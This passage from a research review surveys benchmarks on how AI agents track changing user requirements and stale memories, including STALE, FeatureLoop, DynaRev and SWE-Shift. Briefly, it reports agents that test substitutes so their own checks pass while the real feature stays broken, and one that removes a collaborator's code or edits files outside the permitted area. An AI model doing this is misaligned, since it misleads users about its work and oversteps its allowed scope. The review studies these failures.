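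Simulated users are hard to avoid in such a test because a recorded reply may make no sense once a new agent has done something different, as Kim, Wu and Kim (2026) point out in *SWE-WhatIf*. Zhou and colleagues compared their simulator with five real researchers at 790 moments in past sessions. It intervened at 95.3 percent of the moments when the researcher had corrected the agent, and stayed silent at 94.0 percent of the others. It was less accurate about what the researcher objected to, raising the same underlying complaint only 66.8 percent of the time.

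The main experiments used three invented users, and results differed a lot between them. With all the rules as text, Luna's violation rate on ClawArena had a standard deviation of 18.8 points across these users. Real users differ too. When Kim and colleagues replayed 16 people's past sessions with other models, 14 of the people changed their ranking of the models.

The third benchmark, *SWE-Together* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), involved feedback on the work itself rather than personal preferences. It contains 109 coding tasks rebuilt from 11,260 recorded sessions, with a simulated user who clarifies, adds requirements or objects depending on the agent's progress. TellOnce learned from 60 of the tasks, then worked on the other 49, and was compared with the same agent with no memory of earlier tasks.

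| Model | First version, no memory | First version, TellOnce | Final version, no memory | Final version, TellOnce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 36.4 | 38.2 | 57.6 | 58.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 37.0 | 38.6 | 62.8 | 68.2 |

The scores measure code quality from 0 to 100. The first version is the better test of memory because the agent produces it before the user has commented on the new task. The gain there was under two points. Sol had gained 5.4 points by the end, but TellOnce could also make it revise its work internally up to twice per turn, so some of that gain may come from the extra revisions and not from anything it had learned. The user's comments in the current session improved the result far more than corrections from earlier tasks did.

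### Rules that stay until the user retracts them

In the learning phase, TellOnce removes a requirement only when the user explicitly retracts it, but it can revise or replace one when the user states a lasting change. If the user has asked for short answers, "be detailed this time" does not change that rule, but "from now on, be more detailed" does. Wednesday's instruction to "use whole cents from now on" should therefore replace Monday's rule about decimals.

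This policy protects decisions that matter only occasionally. The rule about canceled invoices in the yearly tax summary would last until December, which it would not do in Copilot's memory. The policy also prevents a language model from dropping a rule because it looks old.

The drawback is that rules stay in force after the reasons for them are gone. Suppose the user says in January, "in this project, do not add new dependencies," because a release is coming up. The release goes out in February, and nobody mentions the rule again. In June the user asks for PDF invoices, which a well-tested library could produce. The January rule still applies, and if the rule has a check, TellOnce will send the agent back whenever it tries to use the library. The agent may end up writing its own PDF code, and the user may never find out why.

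A plain note with the same rule would only have influenced the agent. An outdated rule can do more harm when enforcement works better. TellOnce's instructions to agents put the user's current requirements above learned rules, but in June the user has stated no requirement about dependencies. A successful appeal wouldn't solve the problem either, because it clears only the answer in question and leaves the rule unchanged.

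*PersonaMem-v3* (2026) treats fading preferences as a normal thing for a memory to handle. Its analysis of people's online activity includes interests that weaken without the person saying so, and it recommends giving old signals less weight when later behavior stops supporting them. On its test of tracking changes, the best system scored 79.9 percent and still used the outdated preference in 25.7 percent of cases. An instruction differs from an interest in a product category, because a user who hasn't repeated a rule about dependencies may simply be satisfied that the agent is following it.

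Rules that never expire also accumulate, and TellOnce gets worse at picking the relevant ones as the library grows. It selected 93.3 percent of the rules that applied to a task when the library held 47 rules, and 80.0 percent when it held 497. TellOnce could ask the user every few months whether old rules still hold, or store the reason for each rule and ask again once that reason no longer applies, but Zhou and colleagues tested neither approach. A separate benchmark covers recognizing changes that the user only implies.

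### Tests with changed preferences

The simulated users in the main experiments never changed their preferences, so those experiments don't show how TellOnce handles a revision. Zhou and colleagues tested updates separately, on 16 real corrections from three users. Some corrections replaced an earlier rule, while others refined a rule, repeated one or added a new requirement. TellOnce chose the right kind of update in 15 cases, and in 13 it also identified the right rule to update. It did about as well when the library held 497 rules.

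The errors mostly occurred when several rules were closely related. In the invoicing program, TellOnce might hold one rule for storing amounts and another for displaying them. If it applied Wednesday's change to the display rule, the decimal rule would remain active, and Friday's refunds could fail a check even though they were correct.

In *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback*, Liang, Kruk and colleagues (2026) propose a simpler policy for assistants that fetch objects or shop online. If the agent brings a Coke and the user says, "Actually, I like Sprite most now," the agent rewrites the stored preference. They prove that, under certain assumptions, an agent that does this after its first error makes no more than about one mistake per change in preference, so three changes over 100 tasks would lead to at most about three mistakes. Without such feedback, mistakes keep accumulating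 for as long as the agent is in use.

The proof assumes that the correction reveals the right action and that the update succeeds. Some corrections should add a condition to an old preference rather than replace it. In another of the paper's examples, the user normally likes Coke but prefers tea when sleepy. The same judgment is needed when TellOnce attaches an exception to a rule. If the agent replaces a preference that only needed a condition, or adds a condition to one that should have been replaced, it creates a new error that looks like a faithful record.

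Li and colleagues ran the closest thing to a long trial, with four simulated users who each had 99 sessions over four months. Each user changed five preferences, usually after an agent's action had gone wrong. An agent got credit for a preference only if it chose correctly both before and after the change.

| What the agent had | Correct before and after the change |
|---|---|
| No memory | 11.2% |
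| Three search-based memory systems | 10.8% to 15.0% |
| A memory file, read in full | 25.4% |
| The current preference, stated in the prompt | 98.3% |

Some of the failures are unrelated to revisions, since an agent that never learned the original preference also gets no credit. But the last row shows that the agents were capable of choosing correctly, and that they mostly lacked a clear statement of what the user currently wanted. The users only reacted to what the agent did and never stated their preferences as rules, which made those preferences harder to learn than an instruction like "use whole cents from now on."

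With the memory file, the agent also carried a preference from one setting into the other in 26.9 percent of the cases where a user wanted different behavior at work and in private. One user asked the agent in a personal session to handle one task at a time. The software saved this as a general rule, and the agent then followed it at work, where the same user wanted related tasks organized together. TellOnce records where a rule applies, which might prevent such mistakes, but Li and colleagues did not test it.

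## The STALE benchmark: noticing that a memory no longer holds

TellOnce changes a rule when the user states a lasting change, but people often say something that makes an old note wrong without mentioning the note. STALE, a benchmark from May 2026, tests whether a model notices. The best existing model in its published results got 55.2 percent of the answers right, and most of the memory products scored below 10 percent. Researchers have since reached about 70 percent in two ways, by revising related notes when a new fact arrives and by checking a draft answer against everything that has changed. STALE covers everyday life, though. In a project, a new fact often casts doubt on a goal without determining what should replace it.

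### Changes that nobody states

In one STALE example, a user tells an assistant how much they love their daily 10-mile bike ride to the office. Later the user complains that their doctor wants their leg cast to stay on for at least six more weeks, then asks for the best way to get to a meeting at the office tomorrow. The user never said they had stopped cycling to work, but an assistant that suggests the bike is relying on a stale assumption.

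STALE calls this an *implicit conflict* and distinguishes two types. In a *same-subject conflict* (Type I), the old and new statements concern the same thing. For example, a user who has "been based in Seattle for the last few years" later mentions setting up utilities at a new place in Austin. In a *knock-on conflict* (Type II), the new statement concerns something else but undermines the old one. The leg cast is a fact about the user's health, but it rules out the bike commute. Similarly, a user who sees friends two nights a week may start a night-shift rotation that leaves only one free evening.

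In all of these cases, the assistant may record the new fact perfectly and still fail at the second of the four steps, retiring the old note, because nothing in the new statement identifies that note.

### Earlier tests used stated updates

LongMemEval, an earlier benchmark for chat assistants, includes questions about facts that the user later updated. Assistants now do fairly well on these questions. In *When Memory Updates but Behavior Does Not*, Sun and He (2026) measured 81.6 percent on them before adding any safeguard against outdated facts.

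*From Tools to Teammates* (Rakotonirina, Hamdy and colleagues, 2025) introduces MemoryCode, a benchmark that tests whether language models follow coding instructions that have been updated. The model plays a new employee, and a mentor gives it simple rules over many sessions, mixed with unrelated talk about office life. For example, the mentor may tell it to start every function name with "g_" and later change the prefix to "h_". The model then writes a function, and a program checks whether the code follows the latest version of the rule. The benchmark has 51 rules, 16 of which can change up to eight times, and 360 histories of 1 to 100 sessions each.

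GPT-4o followed about 90 percent of the rules when it received each one alone, but only 30 percent in histories of more than 15 sessions. At 100 sessions, every model followed around 10 percent. The longest history, at 63,000 tokens, fit in every model's context window, so the models missed the latest rule even though it was in their input. Rakotonirina and colleagues tried removing the office talk for one model, which hardly helped. Scores also fell as a rule went through more updates. The models therefore seem to have had more trouble working out which version of a rule was current than finding the rules in a long text.

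These scores come from 2024 models, so they are weak evidence about current agents. The mentor also announced every change, so a model could pass by finding the most recent instruction about function names. That kind of search would not connect a leg cast to a bike ride.

### How STALE works

STALE has 400 scenarios, 200 for each type of conflict. The team started from a list of 104 personal attributes, such as commute, diet and work hours. Language models wrote an old statement and a later one that invalidates it without saying so, then put each into a short chat. The later statement couldn't contain a phrase like "instead of" or refer to anything in the old one. At least one team member reviewed each scenario.

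The two chats are part of a 50-session history of about 150,000 tokens. The other 48 sessions come from LongMemEval, and the team filtered out chats that would contradict the facts or give extra clues. Each scenario has three questions, for a total of 1,200, and the model answers each one separately.

| Probe | Question in the cycling example | What counts as correct |
|---|---|---|
| Direct question | Does the user still commute by bike? | Recognizing that this may no longer be true |
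| False assumption | Since the user enjoys their bike commute, which scenic route could they take tomorrow? | Challenging the assumption or mentioning the new situation |
| Practical request | What is the best way for me to get to the office tomorrow? | A plan that works with a leg in a cast |

The practical request is closest to ordinary use, because it mentions neither the bike nor the cast, but it is also the hardest to score. A language model judged the answers, and its verdicts matched those of human reviewers on 95.8 percent of a sample of 240. Most of the disagreements involved practical requests, where the judge rejected 7 of the 42 answers that people accepted. It never accepted one that people rejected, so the scores on these requests are probably a little low. A vague answer also fails, so a low score doesn't always mean that the tested model relied on the old fact.

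### What the models and memory products got right

The table gives the percentage of correct answers for same-subject conflicts, then for knock-on conflicts. The figures come from *STALE and CUP-Mem*, the team's code repository, which adds Claude Opus 4.6 to the original results. The last row shows results for the team's prototype.

| System | Direct question | False assumption | Practical request | Overall |
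|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92.0 / 69.0 | 30.0 / 14.0 | 71.0 / 55.0 | 55.2 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.0 / 42.0 | 4.0 / 3.5 | 39.0 / 23.0 | 31.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 50.5 / 21.0 | 10.0 / 9.0 | 42.5 / 36.5 | 28.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 35.0 / 9.0 | 2.0 / 2.0 | 29.0 / 17.0 | 15.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 30.0 / 9.5 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 11.0 / 1.5 | 8.7 |
| LightMem | 52.5 / 21.5 | 1.0 / 0.5 | 23.5 / 7.5 | 17.8 |
| Mem0 | 17.0 / 3.5 | 1.0 / 0.0 | 22.0 / 6.5 | 8.3 |
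| Zep | 10.0 / 3.0 | 0.0 / 1.0 | 19.0 / 3.0 | 6.0 |
| A-mem | 13.5 / 8.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 7.5 / 1.5 | 5.1 |
| CUPMEM | 91.0 / 89.0 | 78.0 / 75.0 | 32.0 / 43.0 | 68.0 |

Knock-on conflicts were harder for nearly every system, but the wording of the question mattered even more. Qwen3.5-27B recognized the outdated fact in 76 percent of same-subject conflicts when asked directly, but challenged it in only 4 percent when the question assumed it was still true. A model that can spot an outdated fact may still go along with a user who has forgotten about the change.

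Going along with the user's assumption is less clearly a mistake in a real project than in STALE, where the assumption is always wrong because the dates were chosen so that the newer fact would still hold. If a user writes, "Since we store amounts as decimals, add a rounding step to the refunds," they may have forgotten their switch to whole cents, or they may have changed their mind again. The agent should mention the earlier decision and ask whether it still holds.

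The team ran all the memory products with GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, so it's fairer to compare their low scores with that model's own 8.7 percent than with Gemini's 55.2 percent. Only LightMem clearly improved on GPT-4o-mini's score. The products may do much better with a newer model and explicit updates. *Probing Stability-Plasticity Tradeoffs in Agent Memory through Cognitive Experimental Paradigms* (2026) reports 95.5 percent for A-mem and 42.8 percent for Mem0 on a different test of changing facts, with GPT-5.6 reading the notes.

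The team examined where LightMem failed. When a new fact came in, LightMem found the outdated note among its three closest matches in 60.5 percent of cases, but it classified only 3.3 percent of those notes as needing an update, so both versions usually stayed in the store. For practical requests, it retrieved the new fact 67.8 percent of the time, and 78.6 percent of those answers were still wrong. After the user moved to Austin, for instance, LightMem correctly answered that the user no longer lived in Seattle. But when asked for neighborhood resources in Seattle, it gave Seattle advice, with the old note ranked first in its search results and the best Austin note tenth.

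### Revising related notes when a new one arrives

The STALE team's prototype, CUPMEM, tries to settle such conflicts before anyone asks a question. It sorts notes into ten areas of life, including "health and mobility" and "routine and transport". When the user mentions the leg cast, it proceeds roughly as follows:

1. It extracts the new fact and files it under health and mobility.
2. A language model predicts which other areas the fact might affect, such as transport, and the software collects the notes stored there. It also searches the rest of the store for a few more candidates.
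3. The model decides whether each of these notes still holds. It archives the note about cycling to work as stale. If it can tell that a note is no longer safe to use but not what is true now, it marks the current state as unknown.
4. When the user asks a question, CUPMEM answers from the notes still in force and treats archived ones only as history.

This raised GPT-4o-mini's score from 8.7 to 68.0 percent, higher than Gemini 3.1 Pro's score with the full history. CUPMEM cost about $0.37 per scenario, compared with $0.02 for LightMem and $0.38 for A-mem. The second step seems to work well, since CUPMEM did almost as well on knock-on conflicts as on same-subject ones. But the same people designed the benchmark and the prototype, whose list of areas suits questions about a person's life, so a software project would need a different list.

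Other research supports replacing the old version of a fact when a new one arrives, at least when the update is stated explicitly. In one experiment, *TEPA* (2026) reports 89.0 percent correct answers when the new value replaced the old one and 58.3 percent when the software kept both. *StaleBench* (Murshed, 2026), a separate benchmark from STALE, tested facts such as which team a cyclist rides for. An ordinary search put an outdated version first 53 percent of the time. Sorting the top two results by date put the current version first in 92.5 percent of cases, but the old one was still next to it, and one of the two models that read the results answered worse than with the unsorted list.

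To overwrite a note, however, the software has to recognize that two statements concern the same fact. A common method is to compare how similar the sentences are. Murshed found that this method returned the current version 85.9 percent of the time when each statement used a person's full name, but only 51.3 percent when later statements used short forms, such as "Ebrard" for "Marcelo Ebrard". If dropping a first name lowers accuracy this much, similarity is unlikely to connect a leg cast to a bike ride, so CUPMEM needs a model to predict what a fact affects.

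Newer models may do some of this revision without special software. *Evaluating memory in production agents*, from Letta, a company that makes agent memory software, describes a task in which parts of one rule were scattered across three places. Claude Opus 5 removed the outdated text and reorganized the rest, while weaker models made minimal edits. In another example, Claude Fable 5 worked out a general rule, whereas GPT-5.6 Luna added a fourth dated correction below the existing ones.

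### Checking the answer as well as the notes

CUPMEM did much worse on practical requests (32 and 43 percent) than on direct questions (91 and 89 percent). A weak model's vague answers may explain some of the gap. But as with user corrections, having the right information in the store doesn't guarantee that the agent acts on it.

Sun and He say these failures are also hard to catch because an answer can rely on an outdated fact without stating it. If an assistant suggests only Seattle weekend activities to the user who moved to Austin, it never states that the user lives in Seattle, so a checker that goes through the answer's claims one by one has nothing to correct. When GPT-5.5 checked draft answers this way, it found the outdated assumption in every answer to the false-assumption questions but in only 38 percent of the answers to practical requests.

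Their system, StateAuditor, therefore also starts from the history. It goes through dated excerpts, lists what has changed about the user, and checks whether the draft fits each change. For every change it proposes, a model must quote the old and new statements. Ordinary software verifies that both quotes exist and that the new one is later. If the draft relies on the old state, a model rewrites it.

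Sun and He tested this on all 400 STALE scenarios, with Claude Sonnet 5 writing the drafts. Auditing raised the overall score from 39.5 to 73.6 percent, at about $0.34 per scenario. On practical requests, scores rose from 63.5 to 80.5 percent for same-subject conflicts and from 49.0 to 75.5 percent for knock-on conflicts. Auditing in general accounted for most of the overall gain, since an earlier version without the verified list of changes reached 68.6 percent.

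The 39.5 percent isn't a fair measure of Sonnet 5, because the model received only about 5,700 tokens of excerpts from the history. The excerpts contained both the old and the new statement in only 58 percent of cases.

Auditing can also damage good answers. With a weaker model as the checker, the score on LongMemEval's update questions fell from 81.6 to 57.9 percent. The final version of StateAuditor rarely declared a valid fact outdated, but it rewrote 80 percent of answers in tests where nothing had changed, mostly to ask the user to confirm something. Limiting it to clear repairs cut this to 3 percent and still gave a score of 72.3 percent on STALE. Most users would probably prefer the limited version, because they would soon tire of confirming facts that hadn't changed.

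*TRACE* (2026) reports even higher scores with a Gemini model, 91.2 and 90.1 percent on two groups of 64 knock-on scenarios. But a comparison method called Static already reached 78.1 and 70.3 percent. Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 46 percent on knock-on conflicts in the original test, so a stronger model or an easier setup probably explains part of the improvement. Still, these scores suggest that 55.2 percent is out of date as an estimate of the best systems' performance.

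### From personal facts to project goals

The invoicing program can have the same problem. Suppose that on Thursday, the day after switching to whole cents, the user asks the agent to reword the invoice email and mentions that a new customer in Tokyo will pay in yen. The yen has no cents in everyday use. On Friday the agent adds a refund feature and follows the rule in CLAUDE.md, "store money as whole cents." If it saves a refund of 2,000 yen as 2000, the program's display code, which divides by 100, shows 20.00. The user never said the money format should change, but the rule only made sense while every customer paid in dollars.

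This is a knock-on conflict, so STALE is relevant. An agent that can't connect a leg cast to a bike commute is unlikely to connect a remark about Tokyo to a line about cents. *Revision* is a slightly awkward word here, though, because the user hasn't decided anything yet. A broken leg rules out cycling whatever the user wants, but the yen customer only shows that the cents rule needs attention. The user could store each currency in its smallest unit, convert everything to dollars or handle this customer by hand. If the agent silently picked one, it would be setting the goal itself.

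The best response is often to raise the problem and ask the user about it, but STALE's practical requests don't test this. *When Personal Memory Has No Single Answer* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 541 cases in which a user's stored facts conflict and nothing shows which one applies. Even with complete notes, the models were better at recognizing the conflict than at adjusting their advice or asking a useful question.

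STALE's attributes include some work tasks, active projects and long-term goals, but the published results don't score them separately. *MEME* (2026), a benchmark with 50 histories from personal life and 50 from software projects, gives more direct evidence. Unlike in STALE, the user states how the facts depend on each other, for instance that a certain diagnosis means switching to a certain medication. When the diagnosis later changes, the system has to work out the new medication. Six memory systems, all running on the small model GPT-4.1 mini, averaged 3 percent on such questions, and 2 percent when the user had given no replacement and the right answer was that the current value is uncertain. Scores were very low in both domains. In one software project, the answer should have changed from Hyunwoo Nam to James Lee, but all six systems still gave Nam.

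This suggests that the difficulty isn't limited to personal facts. The prompt made the test harder by asking only for the value. When a different prompt led the model through the dependency step by step, one system reached 34 percent on questions with a replacement and 42 percent on those without.

The best result without such help came from a single notes file maintained by Claude Opus 4.7, which scored 32 and 60 percent on 20 of the histories. Opus recorded what each saved fact depended on, and when something changed, it looked for the notes that depended on it and rewrote them. This cost $1.52 per history, about 23 times the $0.065 for GPT-4.1 mini, and the file became less reliable for exact wording and the order of past changes. Opus barely helped Mem0, which splits conversations into separate facts and loses the wording that connects them.

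Ding and colleagues describe research on updating agents' memory as "revision that is studied, propagation that is not", and *MEME* and CUPMEM are early attempts to address propagation. Users can also write down the reason for each instruction by hand, as Opus did in its notes file. If the line in CLAUDE.md were "store money as whole cents, because all customers pay in dollars," an agent that learned about the customer in Tokyo would have a much better chance of noticing that the reason no longer holds.

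## FeatureLoop, SWE-Shift and DynaRev: acting on a change the agent has been told about

STALE tests whether a model notices a change that nobody states. Three benchmarks from October 2026 remove most of that difficulty by telling the agent about the change, or giving it a way to discover the change, while it works. If the agent still fails, a missing record can't be the whole explanation, so these benchmarks mostly test the last of the four steps, acting on what the record contains.

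Agents often fail to act correctly on a change they have been told about. The best model completed 72 percent of the tasks in one benchmark, 43 percent in another and about 25 percent in the third. Agents' success seems to depend partly on whether the user adds to the goal or reverses part of it.

### Adding to a goal and reversing it

The user's Friday request for refunds *adds* to the goal, because everything they asked for earlier still applies. Wednesday's switch from decimals to whole cents *reverses* part of the goal, because the agent has to stop doing something the user had asked for. Users can also reverse a requirement by withdrawing it without replacing it.

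The difference matters because, as *SpecPath* points out, an agent can handle additions by keeping everything the user has said, but it can't handle reversals that way. Following only the latest message also fails, because the message about cents doesn't mention the invoice emails, which the user still wants.

### FeatureLoop: requirements that only accumulate

FeatureLoop, introduced in *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* (Feng, Wu and colleagues, 2026), tests how agents handle added requirements. Its 61 programming tasks come from 34 public repositories. Each task has two to eight stages, and in the staged versions the agent keeps its files and conversation throughout. Twelve models, all running in Claude Code, attempted every task.

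The simulated user sends two kinds of message. *Evolution feedback* adds or clarifies a requirement, and *completion feedback* reports that something the user already asked for doesn't work. One task extends Excalidraw, a drawing program, in six stages:

1. Selected shapes get a "Grow" menu.
2. The menu creates a second shape, joined to the first by an arrow attached at both ends.
3. The arrow bends and follows when someone drags either shape.
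4. The user can convert a shape to another type without losing its text, style or arrows.
5. Shapes can have blur effects, which also appear in exported images.
6. A shape can act as a mask for the content above it.

The request for arrows that follow a drag is evolution feedback. If the agent's code then leaves an arrow in its old position after a drag, a message reporting this is completion feedback. Everything from earlier stages must keep working, so an agent that breaks the arrows while adding blur fails, even if the blur works perfectly.

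Feng and colleagues ran each task in three ways.

| What the user provides | Tasks completed, all models | Tasks completed, GPT-6 Astra | Average tokens per run, all models |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole spec at the start | 40.3% | 59.0% | 6.9 million |
| Requirements in stages | 51.6% | 68.9% | 12.1 million |
| Requirements in stages, with up to two corrections per stage | 64.1% | 72.1% | 17.8 million |

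GPT-6 Astra did best in all three. In the version with corrections, agents usually managed the new request. When the request contained information they couldn't have had earlier, the new behavior worked after their first response in 77.3 percent of cases. Keeping everything else working was harder, and 11.4 percent of requirements that had worked failed a later check. When a stage failed, agents got it fully working within two corrections only 15.4 percent of the time.

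That last figure makes agents look somewhat worse at using corrections than they are. A stage counts as recovered only if everything the user has asked for so far works, but each correction mentions at most two problems. A bug the agent never fixes also makes every later stage fail, so it counts several times. In one task, Grok 4.6 repaired the first stage of a chat app after a correction, then introduced a crash in the second. The crash remained through the last four stages while the agent kept adding features. Nine TypeScript tasks account for 354 of the 733 failed stages, and agents recovered only 14 of those 354. In the remaining tasks they recovered 26 percent, which is still low.

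Feng and colleagues examined all 263 runs that failed despite corrections. In 75.3 percent of them, the agent didn't try the feature the way a user would, or tested a substitute. One agent's merge routine passed the agent's own test, but the live program still used the old behavior. In the invoicing program, an agent could similarly write and test a function that stores whole cents while the invoice screen still calls the old one. A lasting check built from the user's correction, as in TellOnce, would help only if it tested the screen.

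### What this says about a complete spec

In FeatureLoop, agents that had every requirement from the start failed about 60 percent of the tasks, and they did better when the same requirements arrived in stages. This doesn't necessarily count against writing the whole spec first, because the staged agents also got another turn for each stage. They used 75 percent more tokens on average, and GPT-6 Astra used more than five times as many. Agents with the full spec got only one session, so an agent that stopped too early had no chance to go back over its work.

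*DynaRev* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for agents that use websites, includes a smaller comparison. Five models attempted 30 tasks, once with the whole goal upfront and once with additions arriving along the way, with the same limit on steps in both versions. The staged version scored higher in 32 percent of the pairs, lower in 28 percent and the same in 40 percent. Web tasks differ from programming, but this near-even split suggests that the extra turns explain much of FeatureLoop's gap.

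FeatureLoop shows that a complete spec isn't enough for an agent to finish reliably in one go. A team could still write the full spec and have the agent work through it one feature at a time, as in Anthropic's feature-list design. Feng and colleagues didn't test that combination.

Agents also couldn't make up for an incomplete spec by guessing later requirements. The agent's first version already met all of them in only 14 of the 732 staged runs without corrections. Of the 147 later requirements, 85 took a new direction or depended on information that wasn't available earlier. When users learn what they want by trying the program, as FeatureLoop assumes, a spec that was complete when written will need additions.

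### What happens when the user reverses a requirement

FeatureLoop never withdraws a requirement, so an agent is right to keep every requirement it has been given. DynaRev includes reversals as well as additions. It has 181 tasks, such as finding a flight or a product, and delivers each revision when the agent reaches a set stage, such as seeing the first search results.

The table shows the average share of requirements that agents met, across all five models. The navigation tasks have about five requirements each, and the research tasks about ten.

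| Type of revision | Example | Navigation tasks | Research tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | Consider only nonstop flights | 81% | 49% |
| Override | Choose an overnight flight instead of a daytime one | 72% | 53% |
| Conditional override | Accept an overnight flight if daytime flights cost over $150 more | 81% | 47% |

On navigation tasks, every model scored lower with overrides than with additions, but on research tasks every model scored higher. The overrides and additions were tested on different tasks, so neither result isolates the effect of an override. The number of requirements mattered more. Agents met all of a task's requirements in only 28 to 43 percent of tasks, depending on the model.

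Zhang and colleagues found that an agent's immediate reaction to a revision was a poor predictor of whether it eventually satisfied that revision. The agent's next few actions fit the new instruction in about two thirds of cases, but those revisions were satisfied only slightly more often than the rest. For Gemini 3.8 Flash, the rates were 72.0 percent when the early actions fit and 69.6 percent when they did not. One agent correctly worked out that a cheaper option had become acceptable, then chose the more expensive one anyway. So a user who sees an agent respond sensibly to a change still needs to check the finished work.

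*SpecPath* gives a cleaner comparison because every version of a task ends with the same requirements. In the direct version, the agent receives them all at once. In the other four, the user either repeats them, splits them across messages, replaces an earlier rule or withdraws one. Agents succeeded in 78.8 percent of direct runs and 78.7 percent of the others, so on average the way the requirements were given made almost no difference.

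However, of 100 sets of runs in which the direct version succeeded, 35 had a failure in at least one of the other four versions. In one of these, the user asked for a certain way of handling missing passwords and keys, then replaced it, and the agent kept the old behavior. But an agent that succeeds 90 percent of the time on every version would, by chance, fail at least one of four further attempts 34 percent of the time, so the result is weak evidence that the reversals caused the failures.

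*SpecPath* also used only five programming tasks and made reversals relatively easy. The agent read the whole history before it wrote any code, so it had no earlier code that followed the old rule.

Longer conversations with many reversals gave much worse results. Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When Users Change Their Minds*, built a benchmark called IntentFlux from existing tasks in programming, mathematics, database queries and other areas. A simulated user replaces some requirements and withdraws others before asking for the final answer. On 125 test tasks, the average score was 0.778 when a single message stated the task, 0.734 in a long conversation where nothing changed, and 0.469 in an equally long one with revisions.

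Length alone therefore explains little of the loss. But the unchanged conversation stated the whole task in its first message, so some of the gap may come from receiving the task in pieces. All eight models tested fully solved 58 to 64 percent of the tasks from a single message, but only 18 to 26 percent after the conversations with the most reversals.

These results suggest that agents can usually handle one reversal if it is stated clearly before they start work. They have much more trouble when many old and new requirements are mixed together.

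### SWE-Shift: changes in the middle of the work

A revision like Wednesday's arrives after the agent has already built something. *SWE-Shift* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests what happens then. An agent starts a programming task, and at a set point the software saves the agent's files and history. The agent then continues from that point twice, once with the original task and once with a changed one. The run without the change shows whether the agent could probably have finished the original task.

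The main measure, *paired success*, gives credit only if both continuations succeed, or if the agent had already finished before the change was due. SWE-Shift has 120 scenarios, ten for each of 12 kinds of change, and introduces each change at nine points. All 17 systems did worse after a change. GPT-6 Astra, the best system, succeeded in 67.4 percent of unchanged continuations and 24.8 percent of changed ones, with a paired success of 20.3 percent. Its paired success was about 20 percentage points lower when the change came at one of the last three points than at one of the first three.

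Four kinds of change are closest to the problems in this reference.

**Newly disclosed constraints.** The goal stays the same, but the agent can now see a requirement that was previously hidden. Paired success was zero for 13 of the 17 systems, and the best, Claude Fable 5.1, reached 16.2 percent. Some agents didn't look for the new requirement. In one recorded run, GPT-5.6 Sol finished without looking up a new rule about Unicode characters, although it could have. This is closer to a failure at the third step, loading the record, because the rule never entered the agent's context.

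**Corrective feedback.** A reviewer asked GPT-5.6 Sol to reduce log noise when connections close as expected, but to keep treating missing delivery confirmations as failures. The agent changed the logging but didn't preserve the behavior it had been told to keep. Its code no longer reported a missing confirmation as a failure.

**Revised goals.** In Pylint, a tool that checks Python code, the original request was to turn off the search for duplicate code when a setting is zero. The revised request was that the tool also shouldn't read the files in that case. GPT-5.6 Sol added an early exit to the function that reads files, but missed another part of the program that still compared them. The agent also failed this task without the revision, so the revision may not have caused the failure.

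In **stale evidence** cases, the project and the goal stay the same, but the agent's test results or other evidence come from an earlier state. Paired success was zero for every system. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol switched back to the current source of evidence and made the right edit, but never fetched the evidence again. The run counted as a failure even though the code passed the task's tests.

A user might well have accepted that last result, so SWE-Shift's scores shouldn't be read as the share of usable work. Huang and colleagues published 24 recorded cases in which GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 11 times without the change and 4 times with it. In five of the seven cases where only the unchanged version succeeded, the code written after the change still passed the task's tests. Some of these failures were technicalities, such as editing a test file outside the permitted area. Others would cause real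 damage, as when the agent removed a function that a collaborator had just added and all 39 original tests still passed.

### Restating the goal and starting fresh

Some of these experiments also tested remedies that resemble a living spec. In DynaRev, whenever a revision arrived, Zhang and colleagues rewrote all the user's instructions up to that point into a single up-to-date instruction. On a subset of the tasks, this raised the score of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash from 0.647 to 0.718, and the agent needed fewer steps.

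In IntentFlux, a model kept a list of the requirements still in force and gave it to the agent before the agent answered. This raised the score from 0.367 to 0.467 on conversations with a moderate number of revisions. Ordinary summaries of the conversation hardly helped, probably because a summary can keep both an old requirement and its replacement.

When Zhang and colleagues supplied the exact final list themselves, the agent scored only 0.549, compared with 0.778 when it received the same task in a single clean message. The agent given the list still had the old conversation in its context. This is some of the clearest evidence that a correct record doesn't cancel the influence of outdated text around it.

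In a separate test of five systems, SWE-Shift added three steps in order: telling the agent about the change, showing it the project's current state, and removing the conversation from before the change. Together these steps raised paired success by 6 to 9 points, but the best result was still only 17.5 percent. Removing the old conversation contributed the most in four of the five systems.

A new session could therefore have an advantage over a long one. If Friday's agent starts with an accurate living spec, it never sees the conversation in which the user asked for decimals, but it also loses what Wednesday's agent learned. In DynaRev, a rewritten instruction scored 0.663 when the researchers also cleared the agent's history, barely more than carrying on as before. Restarting the browser as well, which threw away the work in progress, lowered the score to 0.525. A new coding session is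 closest to the 0.663 case, because the project's files remain but the earlier conversation is gone. A progress file might restore some of what the agent had learned, but DynaRev didn't include one.

When the spec changes, the plan has to change too. *RepoMAS* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2026) had a team of agents record newly discovered requirements in a shared draft. The system scored 44.7 when the agents could also revise the division of work, and 30.3 when they could update only the draft. This is weak evidence, because the model was the old GPT-4o-mini and removing other parts of the system lowered the score almost as much. But it supports Kiro's practice of updating the design and tasks along with the requirements.

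The three main benchmarks stay mostly within one session. FeatureLoop keeps the conversation between stages, DynaRev normally keeps every instruction, and SWE-Shift restores the saved history before the agent continues. None of them has the agent write the revision into a spec, end the session and start again from that file, so they can't show whether the agent would record the change correctly or follow a spec better than a conversation.

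FeatureLoop could be extended to test this. In the Excalidraw task, the user might decide after the fifth stage that arrows should stay straight, and a new session would then add the mask. Some runs could begin with a living spec, some with the spec and a change record, and some with only the code. The code from the third stage would still bend the arrows, and any tests the agent wrote for it would still require them to bend.
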